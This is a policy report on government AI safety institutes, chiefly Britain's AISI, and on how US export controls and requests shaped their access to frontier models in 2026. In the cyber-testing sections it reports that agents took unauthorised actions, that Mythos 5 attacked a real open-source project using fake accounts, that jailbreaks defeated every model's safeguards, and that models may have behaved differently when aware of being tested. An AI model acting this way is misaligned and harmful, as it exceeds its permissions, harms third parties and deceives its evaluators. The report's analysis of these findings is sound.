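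The American centre, CAISSI, has a much smaller budget than Britain's AISI. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts CAISSI's operating budget at $15 million, which would still be less than a fifth of AISI's.

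Yet five developers have agreements with CAISSI. Developers have reasons to cooperate with their own government that have little to do with its testers' skill, but a foreign institute has to be useful enough to justify the effort. CAISSI's difficulties may also have made AISI more useful to them. The Associated Press reports that the American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so a developer that wants a government to vouch publicly for its model has more to gain from AISI.

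### What the tests gave developers and the public

The British and American institutes published their first joint pre-deployment evaluations in late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested both models before release, so the developers got the findings in time to act on them. The public saw the results four weeks after Anthropic released its model and about two weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1.

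Outsiders gained more once AISI had tested enough models to compare them. Its December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of results. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still get past every system's safeguards. A single company would struggle to make this comparison because it has such access only to its own models.

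#### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could finish before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit.

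In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. The new checkpoint was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It did so in three of ten attempts. These results are good evidence of how quickly the models were improving. They are weak evidence of what Mythos could do to a well-guarded bank, because both ranges are small networks without defenders and the attacker starts with a foothold inside.

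#### Unsanctioned actions, July 2026

In July 2026 AISI disclosed that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. OpenAI, which had a model involved, says AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that researchers stopped the exercise involving Mythos after about an hour. AISI said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

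The developers learned something about their models that a sealed test might have missed, but in the process the models made real attempts to harm strangers. AISI then looked for the same behaviour in simulation, where it could do no damage. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack in the original incident.

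#### Zero Energy, December 2026

AISI's hardest cyber test so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on defending their systems, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom "Zero Energy", cel mai dificil test*. Unlike earlier simulated networks, this one had no planted route to the target. The models received a goal and an administrator's credential, but no hints. Automated defences protected the network, but no security team was watching it.

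GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs at the UK cybersecurity test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. The five hours reported in headlines was the time of the fastest run. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the median for GPT-6.2 Astra at about 15 hours and $168. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

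A set-up error weakens the result somewhat. It gave both models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials, so the runs show what the models can do inside a network but not whether they could get in. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and disconnected the test from the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had done original security research that it had not seen before. AISI had expected Zero Energy to defeat every model released in 2026.

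The NCSC used the result to urge British organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had tighter restrictions, had already come out two weeks before the findings.

| Test | Results published | Did AISI test before release? |
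|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) and o1 | November and December 2024 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes, in that Anthropic had not released it to the public; whether selected partners had it first is not established |
| Cyber runs with unsanctioned actions | July 2026 | Not established |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | December 2026 | AISI tested the model before release, but whether on Zero Energy is not established |
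| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | December 2026 | Not established |

Therefore, not all of AISI's best-known results are proof of early access. AISI could perhaps have obtained some of them after release, if the developer had supplied a copy of the model without safeguards.

### Whether other states can copy it

In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists estimates that a full-scale US testing centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks it already has. AISI's £60 million, or about $80 million, is near the bottom of the Federation's range for annual running costs.

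Other mid-sized states started with much less. The table shows the funding that governments announced for their institutes or the programmes that house them, with approximate currency conversions. Comparable staff numbers have not been confirmed for any of the six.

| Institute | Money announced | Beside AISI's £60m a year |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50m over five years | Less than a tenth |
| Australia | A$29.9m | In total, about a quarter of one year |
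| Singapore | S$50m for the research centre that became the institute | In total, about half of one year |
| India | ₹205m for the part of the national AI programme that includes the institute | In total, about 3% of one year |
| Japan | Not established; part of a larger government IT agency | Not established |
| South Korea | Not established; part of a larger state research institute | Not established |

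Published tests show a similar gap. In July 2025, all of these institutes except India's took part in a joint exercise on AI agents, covering fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. Unlike AISI, none of these institutes has published an evaluation of an unreleased frontier model.

A small budget doesn't have to rule out early access. AISI had only about 30 researchers when Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has also made its work easier to copy by giving away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it released more of the engineering behind its tests. An institute in Ottawa or Seoul can start with tools that AISI had to write itself. But developers can use the same tools, so a foreign team that runs the same public tests offers them very little.

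Tests also become outdated. Twelve runs of Zero Energy at the median price would cost about $2,000 in model use, which any institute could afford. The main expense is the five months of specialist work, and a model solved the test the first time AISI used it. A state that built one excellent range in 2026 might have nothing of interest to offer by 2028. It would have to keep paying for expertise, with no guarantee of getting a model to test in return.

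### Specialisation as a cheaper way in

A government that can't afford to test everything could become the best in the world at testing one thing. Multilingual testing is the obvious candidate, and Singapore led a joint exercise in 2025 that tested two models in ten languages. But anyone could download those models, so testing them required no developer's permission. AISI has also moved into this area with its own five-language benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask.

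Tests against local infrastructure are scarcer, and many mid-sized states have an equivalent of the NCSC that could help build them. But scarcity alone won't persuade a developer. If a test shows that a model can disable a type of switchgear found in only one country, that country's grid operator urgently needs to know, but the developer may learn little it can use elsewhere. Because the state gets most of the benefit, it would have to offer the developer other inducements. A specialised test is worth more to a developer when the local equipment is also common abroad, or when the test exposes a general fault in the model's safeguards. Before an institute chooses a speciality and spends money on a test range, it should ask the developers' safety teams what they can't test.

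Specialised laboratories can attract resources from AI companies. The British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, and the Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in model credits. A smaller country with one outstanding laboratory might win something similar. But credits cover the use of models and don't include a right to test new ones before release. There is no documented case of a state winning early access through specialist expertise alone.

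### Independence without a right of access

A tester that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to criticize the current one less. Even without suppressing a finding, its director can delay publication until the developer has a fix ready, choose the milder of two accurate descriptions, or accept ten days for testing that needs thirty.

Money is one source of suspicion. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems act as intended, and Microsoft also contributes. These sums are small beside AISI's public budget and go to research grants rather than to tests of the donors' models. The £200 million in credits is a larger worry, although it goes to a different laboratory. The Treasury presented the offer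 as a vote of confidence in Britain, and ministers who have announced such a gift will not want a government institute to quarrel with the donor.

Secrecy makes the problem harder to judge. Mint's columnist writes that AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements but privately voice concerns about new AI systems. Any tester that handles trade secrets needs such agreements, but the agreements also prevent staff from telling the public if a report has left something out.

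A developer that allows only a short test will tend to get a lower estimate of the danger, however honest the testers are. AISI's research in 2026 found that agents achieve more when testers let them use more computing power, and Mythos was still improving when it reached its computing limit in April. There is no public evidence that a developer has shortened a test to get a lower estimate. But when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI had broken through them, AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, as The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

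In September 2026, when AISI's access was in doubt, its spokesperson told ITPro that it was "building our own rigorous scientific understanding of these systems". AISI's defenders add that taxpayers fund it and it has nothing to sell. Both points are fair, but they address commercial bias, and the objection is about dependence.

AISI's publication record is a better answer to the concern that it might trade silence for access. Reports of dangerous capability, such as the Zero Energy result, are weaker evidence than they seem, because a developer may not mind hearing that its product is the most powerful yet. Findings of broken safeguards and bad behaviour are more embarrassing, and AISI has published both. It disclosed finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It also published two other findings when it had strong reason to stay quiet to protect its access. The unfavourable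 finding on GPT-6 Astra came out on 28 September 2026, days after reports that Washington had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI. The analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour followed in October, the month after Anthropic had kept that model's successor from the institute.

CAISI is part of the developers' home government, so it depends less on their goodwill than AISI does, yet CAISI has stopped publishing and AISI has not. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that political pressure could mute its findings. AISI is also part of a ministry, so its independence from its own government may matter as much as its independence from the companies.

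Readers can't tell from AISI's publications what it has held back. AISI has tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries of its blog posts up to late October 2026 name about a dozen. Some of the others appear in longer reports, and many results are probably too dull to publish. AISI could remove much of the doubt, without exposing trade secrets, by listing for every model the dates of access, the version it received, any limits the developer set and any changes the developer requested to the published text.

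## How the developer's home government controls access

In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, its strongest model for finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the EU lost that access within days because the US government barred foreigners from the company's newest models.

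A foreign institute that wants to test an American model needs the developer to agree and the US government to allow it. The government can block access with export controls, which bind the developer by law, or by informally asking the developer to withhold the model. Sometimes officials may not need to ask, because a developer that wants to stay on good terms with the government will try to guess what they would prefer.

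### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems under a scheme called Project Glasswing. At the end of April, the White House opposed the company's plan to raise the number to 120. The evidence for this is one unnamed official who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and whose reasons appear in The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The official feared misuse, and also said that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without degrading the service that federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, already received. The second objection has little to do with danger and amounts to a claim that the US government has priority when computing power is scarce.

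On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, went only to selected organisations. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and placed both models under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic would need a licence to export or re-export the models or to transfer them within the United States. The controls covered every location abroad and every foreign person inside the country, and violations carried financial and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the controls applied to the company's own foreign employees.

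Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide that night, including from Americans, and said it had to do so to be sure of complying. Few online services know the nationality of all their users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed controls to check users' nationality.

Anthropic published its account of the directive the same day, so the order is the best-documented American intervention of the year. The reasons for it are less clear. An unnamed administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Tech Policy Press reports that the claim concerned Fable 5 and came from a researcher at Amazon, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on. That version makes more sense because Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards for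 a jailbreak to defeat. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

The official also told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and turned to export controls after Anthropic declined.

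AISI's earlier work on the models does not appear to have protected it from the directive. AISI and the US government had both helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then the directive had been in force for four days, and it covered foreign governments. Testing in the United States would not have avoided the controls, because they depended on the tester's nationality as well as the model's location. It is not established whether AISI had to give up its access to the two models that month.

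The directive made no distinction between allies and rivals. G7 leaders met at Évian in France during the suspension, and Chatham House reports attempts there to renegotiate a scheme for "trusted partners". It is not established whether any ally formally asked Washington for an exemption and was refused, but later events suggest that none received one. On 26 June Anthropic said the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

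AISI was evidently an exception, because it was testing Mythos 5 in July, when the model attacked a real open-source project. Nobody has published the terms on which the US government agreed to AISI's access, or said whether Anthropic had to ask for permission.

Washington also gained from the dispute. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, to end the export controls, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access. In eighteen days, a home government had used a legal threat to improve its own testing access, which no mid-sized state has done.

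### Requests that are hard to refuse

Officials asked again within a fortnight, this time successfully. On 25 June a source told Axios that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. The article, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), also quotes a memo obtained by The Information, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI still limited the release, and according to Quartz (2026), the first users were partners that the government had vetted.

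Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. The directive, under which Anthropic lost its newest products overnight, probably made refusal look riskier to OpenAI, but it probably wasn't the only reason OpenAI complied.

Later that summer, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government now had to approve the companies on both developers' lists of cyber partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says that the approvals went through a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and told Quartz that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate, since a company that is legally free to refuse a request may still feel pressure to comply because of what happened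 to Anthropic after it refused one.

In the numerical example earlier in this report, a penalty of 12 from the home government was enough to prevent a deal. An uncertain penalty can have the same effect. If the developer sees a one in ten chance that sharing a model will provoke a suspension, and the suspension would mean a loss of 120, the expected loss is also 12. Vague official displeasure can therefore stop a developer from sharing if the worst outcome is bad enough.

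Developers also want many other things from Washington. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", its first such designation of an American company, and the two were in court over it. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Chatham House adds that two of the leading American developers were close to going public, when a dispute with the government would be especially damaging. Contacts have since become closer. On 3 December officials met representatives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to set dates for outside audits and internal controls under a voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

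An episode in June suggests that a developer might restrict foreign access even without an order. The directive named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. Yet The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that American security firms had kept their access to the older Mythos Preview and a European agency had not. The directive did not appear to settle which organisations could keep access, so Anthropic seems to have decided this itself. It did not explain its decisions, and fear of Washington is only one possible reason.

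### Mythos 5.1 and the request to put American testers first

Anthropic launched its next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 was generally available, so AISI could presumably test it from that day like any other customer. But AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. It needed that version to measure the model's full abilities. METR, a private evaluator, did take part in testing before the launch.

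The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI, although similar American organisations had received it, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies. Anthropic had also released Claude 3 in 2024 without giving AISI early access, which ITPro overlooked when it relayed the report on 9 September and called this the first time that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

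AISI and Anthropic have both confirmed that no organisation outside the US had the model, AISI in the letter from its director, Henry de Zoete, and Anthropic in its launch announcement. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, points out that Anthropic also said in the announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to bring in domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Washington therefore already had some say in who would get the model three weeks before anyone reported a request about Britain, though this doesn't show that it had told Anthropic to exclude AISI.

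During the same days, AISI tested OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro. A blanket American ban on sharing with Britain is therefore unlikely to explain the treatment of Mythos 5.1. If such a ban existed on 1 September, either OpenAI ignored it or American testers had already finished testing Astra.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had made a general request to OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were unnamed, but Stan notes that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official also defended the request to Politico instead of denying it. These accounts from two governments are fairly strong evidence that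 officials made the request. No text of the request is public, so its exact scope, its duration and any penalty for ignoring it remain unknown.

The American official described the US-first rule as existing policy for every new frontier model. If so, officials had applied it loosely, because according to Anthropic's account of June, the US government and AISI tested Fable 5 during the same weeks before launch.

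ITPro links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September, before Politico's story appeared. Because Britain already had access to the ordinary versions, withholding the models from AISI could only deny the institute an early start on testing and the copies with fewer safeguards that make its tests informative.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have it before launch? | Basis |
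|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes | Anthropic for Fable 5; a minister in the Lords for both |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | AISI's director and Anthropic's announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office and AISI's director |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Unnamed sources in Politico, as ITPro reads them |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | Not established; AISI was testing it by 12 October | Britain's AI minister |

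A rule that the United States tests first can also deny other countries access before release. On 2 June an executive order asked developers to submit models for voluntary safety testing for 30 days before general release, a period that officials reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. AISI could have the remaining 20 days if American testers finish in ten, but if they use all 30, it gets the model on release day unless the developer postpones the launch. The administration finalised a detailed testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a foreign institute can't look up how long to expect to wait.

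### The reversal of October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters account of the story, says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions.

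Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the next day that Britain had been working with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" is consistent with the government's position throughout, since ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express observes. The claim that Britain lost and regained access therefore depends on press reports and anonymous officials. On the record, the British government has acknowledged only that it did not receive Mythos 5.1.

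The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he said he was confident of future access "as a consequence of the conversations we've had". Talks between the two governments probably helped, since Washington had made the request and only Washington could drop it. But the people best placed to describe the lobbying also get credit for its success. Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had also met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the request became public. No published account establishes whether they discussed AISI.

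Narayan also credited the King's summit with ministers and technology executives. The executives had not imposed the restriction, so the summit could have changed American policy only indirectly, for example if the executives later told the White House that they wanted to keep working with AISI. Nobody has reported that they did, and Narayan may have credited the King partly out of courtesy.

Reuters interpreted the reversal as part of a softer American stance on international AI safety. Its other evidence was a 9 October announcement that developers must report security incidents involving their models. That announcement shows that the administration is more willing to regulate its own companies, but not that it is more willing to share their models with foreigners. Without other evidence, calling the American stance softer describes the reversal but doesn't explain it.

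Another possibility is that American testers had finished with the September models, since Politico had described a request to wait until they were done. In that case Washington could repeat the request for the next generation without contradicting anything it has said. But Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV Profit, describes a change of policy, which suggests that more happened than the end of one review. Neither government has published what it agreed, whether the United States still tests first, or whether Britain gave anything in return. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and several may be partly true.

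### Has AISI received Mythos 5.1?

It is not established that OpenAI or Anthropic had resumed sharing models with AISI. The October reversal allowed Anthropic to share the model with AISI but did not require it to. Narayan named only one of the models under evaluation, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reports of the American request don't mention Google, so AISI's access to Argon doesn't show that either of the other two companies had resumed sharing.

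Later publications don't answer the question either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 October, reports AISI's analysis of the July incident. It describes similar behaviour in other models "across providers", but its abstract names only Mythos 5. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Somebody had therefore tested newer models, but it may have been Anthropic, which can test its own models without giving anyone else access.

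The British government is unlikely to clarify this. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked which recent OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta models AISI had received before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This policy protects trade secrets and spares ministers embarrassment when a developer refuses access. It also means outsiders usually learn of a refusal only through a leak or a letter like de Zoete's.

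AISI continued to work with OpenAI, at least. Its December results on GPT-6.2 Astra came from a copy with the cyber safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers could not get. On 1 September, AISI lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before launch. If it has received the model since then, it can still learn what the model can do, but only weeks or months after American users got access.

### The case for American priority

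Washington's main argument is about defence. The official who spoke to Politico wanted American systems to be secure before partners received new models. Similarly, the official who explained the June directive to Axios said Mythos had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

American officials also worry that a model could be diverted once it is shared. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that this risk figured in the government's thinking in June. Each additional holder is another target for theft. According to The Next Web, unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic was choosing the users at the time, so the leak supports caution about wider access in general more than caution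 about foreign governments in particular.

Washington has a better example in AISI's own record. After the July incident with Mythos 5, an American official could reasonably ask to see better controls before AISI received a more capable successor. But Kumari groups this incident with similar ones in tests of OpenAI's and Meta's models. Keeping a model inside the United States would not have prevented those.

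The last argument is about jurisdiction. The developers are American companies under American law, and the US government will have to answer for them if one of their models causes a disaster. Britain also signed the 2023 Bletchley statement, which gave the leading role in testing to the country where a model is developed. Washington is therefore entitled to a say, though this doesn't show that allies should wait.

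### The allies' case against it

Allies first object that their systems share the same weaknesses as American ones. A British hospital and an American bank may run the same operating system, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit that flaw against either. Chatham House argues that keeping models from foreign safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis that crosses borders, such as an AI-enabled financial crash. It also leaves governments with less evidence and less trust when they need to respond together.

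Delay also helps rivals. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the June controls. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they argued that Chinese models that anyone can download were only months behind the best American ones, and that the controls took the best tools away from the defenders who most needed them. They objected to a ban on using the models, not to the order of testing, so the letter only partly supports AISI's case. But if the lead is only months long, a delay of several weeks uses up much of the warning that early testing is meant to provide.

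Allies also cannot easily rely on American results instead, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports, its ties to the White House have raised doubts about its independence. Allies may also wonder what American agencies do with the flaws they find. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An agency that attacks other countries' computers sometimes has reason to keep a flaw secret instead of having it fixed. There is no evidence that this motivated the request to withhold models from AISI, but a British minister would be unwise to dismiss the possibility.

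Unpredictability is a separate problem. Anthropic, which has said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, objected that the June directive did not follow a transparent process based on technical facts. A mid-sized state might find an unfavourable rule easier to manage if it could read the rule in advance. AISI could plan its staff and computing time around a ten-day wait, but not around a phone call. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June directive may be only the start of a move to treat AI development as a security matter, in which case such calls will become more common.

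The disagreement is mainly about how long the American head start should last. Washington has a reasonable case for a head start of a few days or weeks with a dangerous new model if it uses the time to repair its own systems. That case is much weaker when American companies already have the model and an allied government's testers do not, as happened with Mythos 5.1, and weaker still when the public can buy a version with safeguards. The June tests of Fable 5 suggest that the two governments can test a model at the same time. This would give AISI more time before release and let each government check the other's results, but Washington would have to trust AISI to keep the model secure and its agents contained.

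## Law as leverage: testing duties and the threat of exclusion from a market

Access under an agreement lasts only as long as both the developer and the US government want it to, as Britain found in September 2026. To make access more secure, a government can require it by law and make compliance a condition of doing business in its territory.

A legal duty attaches a penalty to refusal. As in the earlier bargaining example, this improves the state's terms only if a breakdown would hurt the developer more than the state. A law also makes the threat of exclusion easier to believe. A minister who has to decide in launch week whether to ban a popular product will be tempted to back down, while a regulator with a statutory task and a published penalty has less room to do so. If the duty binds every developer, giving testers three weeks doesn't put a company three weeks behind its rivals.

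But no Australian or British law binds the United States government. If Australia required a test that the US government had forbidden, the developer could obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Australia. Australians would then go without the model, and their government still would not have tested it.

### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Politicians who promise "mandatory testing" may mean any of four obligations.

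A duty to test one's own model leaves the developer to choose the tests, run them and judge the results. A duty to hand over results gives officials those findings, but they still have to trust the company's choice of tests. A duty to admit a government tester lets the state's own staff, or experts it appoints, work with the model directly, as AISI does by agreement. A duty to wait for approval means the company can't release the model until an authority consents, as with a new medicine.

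A law can give a government the right to send in testers without the power to stop a launch, or the power to stop a launch based only on the company's own documents. Timing is a separate choice. A right to test a model that is already on sale helps a regulator punish a breach, but it gives the state no warning before release. To secure pre-deployment access, a law must therefore require companies to admit testers before they release a model.

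| Duty | What the government gets | Closest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test one's own model | Some assurance that tests took place | Article 55 of the EU's AI Act |
| Hand over results | The developer's findings | Article 91 of the AI Act; Article 32 of South Korea's Framework Act |
| Admit a government tester | Its own findings | Article 92 of the AI Act, for models on the market; Australia's proposal, which has no timing yet |
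| Wait for approval | A veto over release | A British parliamentary committee's proposal |

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The best evidence on how many states impose such duties comes from Schwab and colleagues, whose definition of a middle power this report uses. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers collected laws, official guidance, strategies and bills from the twenty jurisdictions, using only official texts as sources. They found 101 instruments that either defined general-purpose AI, or a recognised subclass such as generative AI, or contained provisions on risks specific to such models.

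The team copied every provision in each instrument that dealt with risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting. They made one record for each section of a law or document, noting who bears the duty, when it applies and what legal force it has. Where a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for every jurisdiction.

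The search found 136 provisions on evaluation across sixteen jurisdictions, only six of them in binding law. Four of the six require somebody to carry out an evaluation. One requires the European Commission to assess some products built on general-purpose models before they reach the market. Another is a Brazilian judicial resolution on audits of the AI that courts use. By the paper's count, the other two, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model.

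The non-binding provisions are also undemanding. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment and thirty allow for an independent third party, with some overlap. Most name a type of test but don't set a benchmark or define failure. A regulator would struggle to enforce such a demand for "safety testing", because a company could run almost any test and report that it had complied.

Outside the EU, governments have mostly sought alternatives to a legal duty, such as voluntary testing and published methods. Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on bodies whose existing powers apply to someone other than the developer. New South Wales, for example, requires state agencies to check whether an AI system resists being shut down, but this binds the agencies that use the system, not its developer. Japan's rules for government suppliers work in a similar way. A Japanese expert said that companies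 there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", but a company in San Francisco probably would not.

Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills with binding evaluation duties, but none had passed by the end of July. Chile's bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

Enforcement is weaker still. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only evaluating body that can act on its results.

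These counts show where a government has written a lot, not necessarily where it has imposed a lot. The team also left out defence and national security, where governments often don't publish their rules, so a confidential arrangement for testing cyber or weapons risks would not appear. And the framework borrows from the EU's own law, which makes the EU look more complete, as the paper acknowledges. These limits seem unlikely to overturn the main result. A confidential duty on American companies would be hard to keep secret, given how readily they object to public ones.

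### South Korea's Article 30

The paper's inconsistency about South Korea, mentioned earlier, concerns Article 30 of the country's Framework Act on AI. The evaluation section counts the article as a binding duty on developers, but the abstract does not.

The wording of the statute supports the abstract. In the text that the National Assembly passed in December 2024, Article 30 mainly allows the science minister to support organisations that voluntarily verify or certify the safety of AI. It adds that a company shall "endeavour" to obtain verification before it provides high-impact AI, and that public bodies should give preference to verified products. The clause is part of a binding law, but it only requires the company to make an effort. High-impact AI also means AI in sensitive uses, such as healthcare or energy supply, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. The researchers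 had no fluent reader of Korean and relied on AI-assisted translation with expert checks, but the confusion more likely arose because one passage classifies the clause by its legal status and the other by its content.

Article 32 of the same Act matters more to a frontier developer. It requires operators of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to submit the results to the minister. The article relies on self-assessment and does not give South Korea's safety institute a right to run its own tests. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of at most 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is too small to influence any frontier developer's launch date.

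### What the European Union can demand

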